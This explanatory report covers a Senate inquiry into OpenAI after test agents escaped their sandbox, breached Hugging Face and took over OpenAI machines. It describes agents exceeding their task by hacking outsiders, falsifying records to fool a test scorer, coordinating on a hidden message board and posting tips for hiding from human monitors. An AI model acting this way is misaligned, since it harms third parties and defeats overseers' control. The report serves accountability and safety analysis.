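# Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach

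## The Hugging Face breach and what was known by 9 September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, and opened a Senate investigation of an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Hawley, who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, called OpenAI's decision to keep testing "reckless". He asked Altman sixteen questions and requested documents by 1 October.

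OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Hugging Face is a New York startup that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. By the time Hawley wrote, the public record of the breach consisted of company notices, one conference talk, two long reports and a growing number of press stories, which disagreed on some points.

### Why OpenAI tests hacking with the safeguards lowered

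An AI agent is an AI model that has been given a task to work on by itself. It runs programs, opens websites and looks at the results, moving from step to step without waiting for a person. Current models also write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and people can read it to check on a model. Most of what people outside OpenAI know about why these agents acted as they did comes from their chains of thought.

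Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how good the model is at hacking. One of its tests is ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a weakness. The agent has to break in through that particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof.

The models that OpenAI sells have filters that block high-risk hacking. OpenAI turns these filters off when it tests a model's hacking ability, because otherwise the test would mostly measure the filters. The company wants to know what the model can do without them so that it can decide how strong the safeguards need to be at release. This is reasonable, but it means that a capable model, instructed to hack, is restrained by little except the isolation of the test environment.

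A test environment, or "sandbox", is a closed set of computers in which a company tries out a model and which the model is not meant to leave. OpenAI's hacking tests gave the agents no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install ordinary software to do their work, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they could fetch software packages from an internal store, which could download them from the internet. Many agents shared this store and could see traces of one another on it. Most of what went wrong happened through this one machine.

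### What the agents did

The trouble started during training rather than in a hacking test. On 12 May an agent that could not get at a file it needed left a note in the package store, asking whether any other agent had a copy. Other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own, and over the following weeks they came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the store to get onto the internet. OpenAI had not intended either use, though an internal team saw some of this activity at the time. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI took it down, cleaned it up and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

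A new board appeared the next day, built by agents that were mostly stuck. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. This was unplanned, since it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is exploitable, but it left many very persistent agents working on problems with no honest solution.

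On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that their owners had left exposed on the public internet, and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents found flaws in Hugging Face's own software and began running their own commands on its servers. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August ("the August report"), the agents went from a first foothold on a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production machines. They copied four private code repositories, took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and made some private test data public on the site, part of it encrypted. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

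The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own research network, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of a cluster of machines there. An internal alarm about this activity finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. The company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### The outside review's account of numbers and motive

In late July OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work. Their report, published the same day as OpenAI's own, has the best figures on the agents' conduct.

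OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them took part in the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but without its usual filters.

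The agents using the board had something like an organisation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents who took them often passed parts on to others. They had conventions for claiming a job or calling a halt. Some agreed to ruin their own chances on their assigned task to run an experiment that would help the rest. But in one message OpenAI published, an agent complains that another is blocking the queue and ignoring requests to pause.

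The reviewers concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer for their test worked. OpenAI had said in July that they broke in to steal the test's answers, but the reviewers found that the agents already had them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the reviewers' work, reports that within four hours the agents had found a general method for producing the flag for any task. Something in the published paper on ExploitGym led them to conclude that the scorer would also check how an agent had got its flag, and would fail any agent that had cheated. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer.

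OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so an agent could have submitted its flag on the first evening and passed. OpenAI says the whole campaign did not improve the agents' scores.

Before joining the attack, many of the agents wrote that it was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. The reasons they gave for joining were mostly that the board's research would be useful and that other agents had asked for help. Deception of people seems to have been minor. The reviewers searched for it, and the worst cases they found were about as serious as a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents also made elaborate efforts to falsify their own records, but these were meant to deceive the scorer.

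The counts of agents look reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they held the records of the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant traffic. The account of the agents' motives is less certain. It rests on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which the three reviewers could not read in six days. They had AI agents read them instead, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. They found it error-prone and biased toward whichever agent it was reading about, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries faked by the agents under review, though all the fakes the reviewers found were small and obvious trials.

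### How the story came out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into part of its production systems, and that it had logged more than 17,000 separate actions. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had reported the breach to law enforcement and did not know whose model was behind the attack. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters mistook the attack logs for an attack and blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines.

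OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected any of OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm went off in OpenAI's own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They called Hugging Face and learned that the two companies had been looking at the same intruder.

OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July, one day after making the connection, but two of its statements needed qualifying. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the activity inside OpenAI, but six days after Hugging Face had removed the agents. OpenAI also described the main model as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype and that no release had ever been planned. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one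 of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

Others in the industry wanted more information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026), and the company promised a technical report without giving a date. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that during the breach the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They had used one account as a relay and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI said agents had also got into "a few accounts" more during other tests. Its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion, it said.

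On 5 August, at the computer security conference Black Hat, OpenAI researchers publicly disclosed for the first time that the agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems had continued after Hugging Face removed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) led its story with the staff's failure to notice the message board for weeks. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, reported alarm in Congress about other AI companies as well as OpenAI. Anthropic, a rival company, had reviewed its own records after the breach and found that several of its models had also hacked into companies from supposedly sealed environments, and Meta then found the same.

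The full reports from OpenAI and the outside reviewers came out together on 26 August, at 37 and 91 pages respectively, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's report covers everything from May to the clean-up. The reviewers' report covers much less, and within days the press was reporting on its narrower scope.

### The limits on the outside review

On 3 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted the review. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, summarized the report in a letter to the company, writing that OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed data on only one week and limited other access (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

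The reviewers had already published most of the terms of their review. It officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They had six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and the reviewers had to paraphrase the others. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

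They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. In a footnote, they admitted they had been aware that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal made the more general point that groups like METR get access only if the company allows it, and have to consider whether it will let them in again. The reviewers respond that OpenAI was forthcoming, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and set an excellent precedent. The criticisms and the reviewers' response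 can both be true. The review is good evidence of what the agents did in the week of 7 July, and it includes much that is unflattering to OpenAI.

The outside review's seven questions leave out matters that are important to a Senate investigation. They did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the compromise spread, how well the company investigated it or whether its planned fixes are adequate. They also excluded the events of May and June and those after 13 July. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The review offers almost no evidence on whether people at OpenAI acted properly, which is the subject of Hawley's charge of recklessness, and the only detailed account is OpenAI's own.

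### The German website

A day after the *Times* report, a discovery that neither document had mentioned became public. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, had searched the open web in late August for signs of stray AI agents. The Next Web reported that nobody had tipped them off. They found that agents had been using DseWiki as a message board since May. DseWiki was a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit but hardly anyone still used.

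Counts of the agents' activity on the wiki vary. Nolan gives more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted using 3,700 different names. Blumenthal's letter refers to nearly 20,000 posts on an "abandoned" site, though the site still had moderators, who began deleting the agents' pages in June. One agent then posted directions to a backup page. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The agents shared test answers, ways round OpenAI's restrictions and tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

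The wiki posts were a separate incident from the Hugging Face breach and probably involved different agents. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, these agents were working on some sort of web research test. OpenAI had given them web access for it, so they did not have to bypass any barrier to get online. Posting on an open wiki is also much milder than taking over another company's servers.

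The incident was damaging because OpenAI had known about it and not said so. Reuters, which broke the story on 4 September, reported that company officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier, and quoted unnamed employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that story ran. It denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had found out. The Nightingale researchers had noticed that the agents' posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that staff had seen the posts and shut the agents down. That evidence is circumstantial, but it is consistent with the Reuters report.

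In its defence, OpenAI said that the wiki was another case of a kind of misbehaviour it had already described publicly, and that the industry has no standard for when to report such incidents. It promised to publish its own reporting framework within weeks. No American law required it to disclose the incident, but European law may have. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when the report arrived.

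OpenAI said on 28 July that it knew of nothing else on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it said so again in September. Read narrowly, that statement still holds. But someone who read it in July would have been unlikely to guess that it was compatible with thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on a stranger's website. After DseWiki, it became hard to take any of the company's statements about the extent of the problem as complete, including the August report.

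### The week of Hawley's letter

On 9 September, the day Hawley wrote, Fortune (2026) reported that the list of sites was still growing as other researchers joined the search, and that they attributed the new finds to a different group of agents from the one that had attacked Hugging Face. The sites included a high school chemistry wiki and the personal pages of some Polish tech workers. TechSpot judged the activity closer to spam than to hacking, although it too involved getting round restrictions.

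OpenAI was meanwhile releasing its next model, Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Without readable reasoning, the outside reviewers of the breach would have had only the 70,000 messages and a log of commands, with very little evidence of why any agent had joined the attack.

Hawley also used two statements that AI researchers made the same week, though neither was directly about the breach. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade.

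## What Hawley's letter says and asks for

Hawley dated his letter Wednesday 9 September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to respond. The letter requested documents, and OpenAI could refuse without legal penalty. Axios first reported it on the 10th, in *Scoop*. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* for the trade site CyberScoop, instead dates the letter to Tuesday, although the copy attached to the article has 9 September in its file name. The Associated Press story *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), published by ABC News, dates the start of the investigation to Thursday, the day the news broke.

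Hawley wrote that he would investigate the hacking "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", meaning the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. But Axios describes his sixteen questions as being about the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's response. If so, the investigation is much narrower and more manageable than his statement suggests.

### The reasons Hawley gave

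Hawley wrote that he was acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence". Axios took this to mean the findings in the August report, which was two weeks old by then. Newer material was available, and Blumenthal used the *Times* story and the German wiki in his own letter to Altman. But the August report fits Hawley's main complaint best, because OpenAI acknowledged there what its staff had seen in late May. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue the tests after staff had seen this.

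He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from that report. OpenAI did black out parts of it, but outsiders cannot tell whether those parts are embarrassing or, for example, describe security flaws that would help other hackers. An unredacted copy would show which, and it should be one of the easiest things for OpenAI to supply, since it already exists.

Hawley was right that the outside reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led up to the attack and what came after it. The reviewers had published those limits themselves. Kapko reports that Hawley also faulted OpenAI for not giving them more details and resources. The criticism about resources is weaker, because OpenAI allowed the reviewers extra days and free model use, and their main difficulty was the narrow scope.

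The letter's least supported claim is about extinction. Hawley wrote that "three Anthropic researchers" had that week publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Kapko attributes the figure to one Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but the passages Kapko quotes contain no percentage. *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, a Reuters story carried in Deccan Chronicle, mentions two researchers, and neither Axios nor the Associated Press names a third. There may have been a third, but this coverage shows only one estimate above 10% and one warning without a number. Hawley's questions about Hugging Face do not depend on the extinction claim.

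Hawley also asked what might happen if AI agents hacked into banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure. The worry is reasonable, because the agents in July took over another company's servers without anyone telling them to, though they were trying to fool the scorer of a test, which is very different from attacking a power grid. This is also the part of the letter most obviously relevant to a subcommittee on disaster management.

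Finally, he asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Altman cannot settle that, because courts and legislatures decide liability, but OpenAI could tell the subcommittee whether it has compensated Hugging Face, what the two companies have agreed and whether its insurance covers this sort of damage. Those facts would be more useful than the company's opinion of the law. Hawley gave his own answer at a hearing on 30 September, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

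### The sixteen questions and the documents

According to Kapko, Hawley wants internal communications, extensive technical information and the reasoning behind the decisions of OpenAI's leaders. Reuters mentions records of the company's policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity. Axios adds that the request for policies and procedures extends beyond the incident. Axios, Reuters and CyberScoop only summarize the questions and document requests by subject, but the full list is in the letter attached to Kapko's article.

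OpenAI had already published a good deal on some of these subjects and almost nothing on others.

OpenAI had disclosed more about what the agents did than about anything else. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* summarizes the August report's timeline, which runs from May to July. On 26 June, a flaw in how login tokens were refreshed gave the agents administrator access. If the subcommittee asks only for the story of the breach, it will mostly receive this timeline again. The logs and the agents' transcripts would add more, because the subcommittee could use them to check OpenAI's account of the weeks that the outside reviewers did not cover.

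The public record contains much less about who knew what and who made the decisions. OpenAI says its staff did not understand the implications of what they saw in late May. The Next Web noted that this leaves open why the tests restarted in July, who authorised the restart, and where staff reported the May observation, if they did. These questions can be answered only from internal records. The useful ones would be messages between the team that saw the activity and its managers, any incident ticket, and whatever approval the July restart required.

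Records written at the time are much better evidence than a new explanation from the company, which by September had an obvious interest in saying that nobody had understood the danger. A lack of records would also be informative, since it would suggest that the warning never got very far. The charge of recklessness depends on these records more than on anything else Hawley requested, because they could show what people knew when they went ahead. Fifteen states had already told OpenAI to preserve evidence, so the company had notice to keep them.

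In response to the breach, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its most advanced models until it finished some security work. It had also publicly promised to monitor chains of thought across advanced training and use. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its released products made its models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But its hacking tests run without those safeguards, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the same thing could happen again in a test. To judge that, the subcommittee would need evidence about the test environment, such as what happened when people tried to break out of the repaired version and what conditions OpenAI set for resuming training.

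The date of the policies matters because those in force in May would show whether an employee who saw an agent on the internet without permission was supposed to report it or stop the run, while any that OpenAI rewrote after the breach would not.

Hawley also wrote that Americans deserve the details of "other incidents of AI models going rogue", which seems to cover the German wiki. The most useful document would be a list of every such incident OpenAI knows of, with the date its executives learned of each. Comparing the list with the company's public statements would show how long it had kept quiet about the wiki, and whether it was keeping quiet about any other incidents.

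Hawley's request is so broad that it leaves OpenAI a lot of choice about what to send. OpenAI could meet much of it with policy manuals and another copy of its timeline, and hold back the messages from May. The Next Web warned that letters from Congress often produce "documents that answer nothing".

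## Was it reckless to keep testing the agents?

Hawley's main charge is that OpenAI saw its agents misbehaving and kept testing them. Deccan Chronicle reports that he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing the tests. According to Axios, he criticized the company for not taking more drastic action once researchers knew their agents had gone rogue. The Axios version is broader, since OpenAI could have kept testing and still taken drastic action, such as cutting the test environment off from every other machine.

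The charge of recklessness covers three decisions. OpenAI kept testing after a team saw agents misbehaving in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alarm. On 7 July, the company restarted its hacking tests, two days after finding that agents had taken over the package store. Press coverage of Hawley's letter is mostly about May, but the June and July decisions look worse.

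When the letter came out, OpenAI gave Kapko a statement that called the breach a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to the company's published account of 26 August. The statement did not address the word "reckless", so OpenAI's defence at that point was the 26 August account.

### What "reckless" means in law

A senator doesn't have to use "reckless" in its legal sense, but that sense is useful because it distinguishes a company that failed to notice a danger from one that noticed it and carried on.

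The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for criminal law, and many states have drawn on it. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A person is negligent if they take the same kind of risk without being aware of it, but should have been aware. Negligence also requires a gross deviation, so the difference is whether the person was aware of the risk.

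Civil courts, which deal with compensation, use a looser test. The Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* summarizes the law of civil wrongs, and judges often follow it. Under it, defendants can be reckless without having grasped the danger if they knew facts that would have made it obvious to someone else in their position. The precaution they skipped must also have been so small a burden compared with the risk that skipping it shows indifference. Ordinary negligence in a civil case is a lack of reasonable care.

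This difference matters because OpenAI's main defence is that its staff saw the facts but did not understand them. That is almost a complete defence under the criminal definition, but it works under the civil one only if other competent people would also have missed the danger.

Either way, the risk has to be specific, and here it is the risk that the agents would break into someone else's computers. Knowing that agents are swapping notes is very different from knowing about that risk.

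The charge of recklessness has four parts: someone at OpenAI knew of the risk, the risk was serious, OpenAI had no adequate reason to take it, and taking it was a gross departure from proper care.

### What staff knew at each date

Nearly all the dated evidence comes from OpenAI. Its investigators worked out much of what the agents had done only after the breach, so those findings don't count as things OpenAI knew in May or June. The table uses the August report to separate what OpenAI knew in those months from what it learned after the breach.

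| Date | What the agents did | What staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note on the package store | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | Around this date a team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the store | Nothing until the next day |
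| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network for open connections | Responders traced the scan to a hacking test, saw the message board and advised against stopping the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover and shut the store down |
| 7 July | Began a new round of hacking tests | The August report does not say who approved the restart |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and built a new board | No sign that anyone noticed |
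| 10–12 July | Found and used Hugging Face credentials | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 19 July | Took control of machines in OpenAI's own network | An alarm went off and staff stopped the tests |
| 20 July | | Staff connected the agents with the Hugging Face breach |

The Next Web dates the restart to 8 July, but OpenAI's technical report gives 7 July. The confusion probably comes from the timeline in OpenAI's blog post, which puts the rebuilding of the store under 8 July. According to the technical log, which is more exact, the rebuilt store came online early on 6 July UTC. Agents got past the repaired barrier and were back on the internet less than two days later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when it was still the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco.

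The alarm of 27 June is the most damaging entry, but OpenAI describes it in only one paragraph of the technical report. It does not appear in the report's closing list of key events or in the blog post that most people would have read. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted it the same day.

### Whether anyone knew of the risk

OpenAI says very little about the May observation, except that the company did not yet understand what it implied for containing its models. It adds that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' messages. If so, the people who could have stopped the tests did not know the most worrying fact, and those who did know it failed to recognise its importance. This would be a serious failure of communication, but not conscious disregard of a risk.

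This account of May is plausible. Agents in training find odd shortcuts all the time, most of them trivial, and an agent leaving a note to ask for a missing file is more funny than worrying. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July board told OpenAI about it either, and only a handful considered doing so, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

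The decision on 27 June is much harder to explain in the same way. The on-call staff found that agents in a hacking test were using the store as a message board and as a "network pivot", a machine that an intruder uses to reach other machines. They understood the activity well enough to describe it correctly, and still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Most likely, they took the alarm as a sign that the test was working, because the agents were supposed to be hacking. That is an understandable mistake, but they made it after seeing what the agents were doing.

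The June alarm also weakens OpenAI's account of what its leaders knew. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board during the incident, but on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. Both statements can be true if nobody reported the finding to those leaders or revisited it. But OpenAI can no longer suggest that the information was confined to a research team with no security role.

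By 5 July OpenAI had further warning beyond the May observation. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands on the store. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this inquiry showed the agents had compromised the store. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. So before the restart, OpenAI's security staff knew that its agents had found a previously unknown flaw in the machine that separated them from the internet. The agents had held administrator control of that machine for more than a week.

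Executives may have had an earlier and more general warning. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard's shortened version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reported that the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and that no new security measures followed.

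Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks this exchange would settle a lawsuit. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) predicts that the story will be "Exhibit One" and that punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, will be high. He compares it to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The comparison is only partly fair, because the case against Ford was that it knew about the defect that burned people. On this evidence, OpenAI's executives knew that monitoring was poor. That was a reason to expect some kind of trouble, but it falls short of knowing that agents would get out and attack another company. The *Times* reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported, but it is less clear which tests the employees meant. OpenAI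 never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, so a release deadline would be an odd reason to rush that model's tests.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* story. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. If so, Altman, to whom Hawley addressed his letter, may know less about the restart than Brockman and Stuckey do.

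Reuters' later story, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Five people told Reuters that staff had complained to leaders and the board since before ChatGPT. Those complaints were about outsiders, including foreign governments, stealing OpenAI's technology. They show that OpenAI put speed ahead of security, but they have little to do with agents breaking out.

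### How serious the risk looked before the breach

Knowing how the tests ended makes the danger look more obvious than it was. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. If nothing like it had happened before, a reasonable person might have thought it very unlikely.

Yet these tests were meant to find out how dangerous the models were as hackers. OpenAI had taken a persistent, unfiltered model, told it to break into things and given it far more time to think than its products get. Then the agents broke into the store. If OpenAI ran the tests because it took the danger seriously, it cannot easily say afterwards that the danger was unimaginable.

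How bad things looked in May depends on what the team saw. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports researchers' findings that agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities nearly two months before the breach. OpenAI had disclosed some of this in August. It said that on 26 May agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed, used them to create a repository and set up a relay on the site for reaching the rest of the web. OpenAI describes this as part of unrelated research and has no evidence connecting it with the July attack.

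Whether it was reckless to keep testing in May depends on what forbidden internet access staff had noticed, which the August report does not specify. If it included the use of strangers' accounts, then someone at OpenAI knew by the end of May that the risk to outsiders had already come true. If staff saw only an agent looking for a file it needed, the risk would have seemed small.

Leaving the store unrepaired also did harm during training, which Hawley overlooks by focusing on testing. According to Willison's notes on OpenAI's conference talk, training of the "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, about two weeks after the team's observation. OpenAI confirms that this model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. The company later found in the training records that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, and that training sometimes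 rewarded them for it. The model had therefore practised this behaviour before anyone gave it a hacking test. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the trend at the time, so it is evidence of negligence but only weak evidence of recklessness. But if OpenAI had acted in May, it might have had a better-behaved model as well as a safer test environment.

### Whether the tests had to go on

The law allows some dangerous conduct if the reason is good enough. Surgeons, for example, may take risks with patients that nobody else may take. OpenAI's need to measure what its models can do is a decent reason for testing them.

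This justifies turning off the filters, but not the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, and ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not affect how well the agent hacks, so OpenAI could have monitored the agents and still measured their ability. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI tuned its reviews after the breach to look for this sort of behaviour. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a crude monitor would have had a lot to find.

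The case for restarting quickly is weak too. Delaying tests of a model that is about to reach customers has drawbacks, but this was a research prototype, and it is hard to see who would have suffered from another week's wait. OpenAI also tests models that it keeps for its own staff, with good reason, but none of the documents from August includes a reason for resuming work on 7 July in particular.

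The company also showed later that it could act fast. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely, at first denied the research environment's workloads any outbound connection, cut off their access to the package store, and then removed the store. These measures must have disrupted a lot of research. But under the civil definition, recklessness depends on whether the precaution was a small burden relative to the danger, and two weeks earlier OpenAI could have applied the same measures to the hacking tests alone, with much less disruption.

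The best part of OpenAI's defence is that it took precautions before the restart. In two days it took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new jobs the shared login, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and restricted what they could ask the store to do. That it did this work over a holiday weekend suggests it was not indifferent to the risk. The log records three attempts on 6 July to reach outside websites through the rebuilt store, all of which failed.

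The repairs dealt with particular flaws, but the agents had shown that they would look for flaws and were good at finding them. Fixing only the known flaw is a sensible response to a bug, but much less so when agents with the same skills are about to get another try with nobody watching. The August report does not mention anyone trying to break out of the rebuilt store before the agents did.

### How far OpenAI fell short of proper care

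Several state attorneys general made a milder accusation than Hawley's. In a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they wrote that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. This accuses OpenAI of negligence, regardless of what anyone there was thinking. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair answer for the first escape but a poor one after 5 July, because by then OpenAI had seen the same agents find an unknown flaw in the same software.

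Some of the failures were also basic. The agents shared one login to the store, so a flaw in login handling could make any of them an administrator. Many tests depended on a single machine that could reach the internet. In its lessons from the breach, OpenAI describes limited access rights, separation of systems and strong authentication as "core security fundamentals", which they already were in May.

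OpenAI was also slow to stop a test once it wanted to. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first steps to shut down the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage and took control of the underlying machine. Such a delay isn't unusual when people are investigating a confusing alarm, but OpenAI had no quick way to halt one kind of test everywhere. It set out to build one after the breach.

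However, OpenAI's rivals were doing no better. Google has joined Anthropic and Meta in disclosing that its models broke out of tests. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, but the security practitioners it consulted also think OpenAI's report leaves open what standards the industry should adopt. Without a written standard, it is difficult to show that OpenAI grossly departed from one.

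Courts can find a company negligent even if it followed industry custom, though. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats at fault for lacking working radios, which would have picked up a storm warning, even though tugboats did not generally carry them. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that an entire industry can fail to take reasonable precautions. Radios were cheap and the storm was foreseeable. A monitor that OpenAI had already built is a similar sort of precaution.

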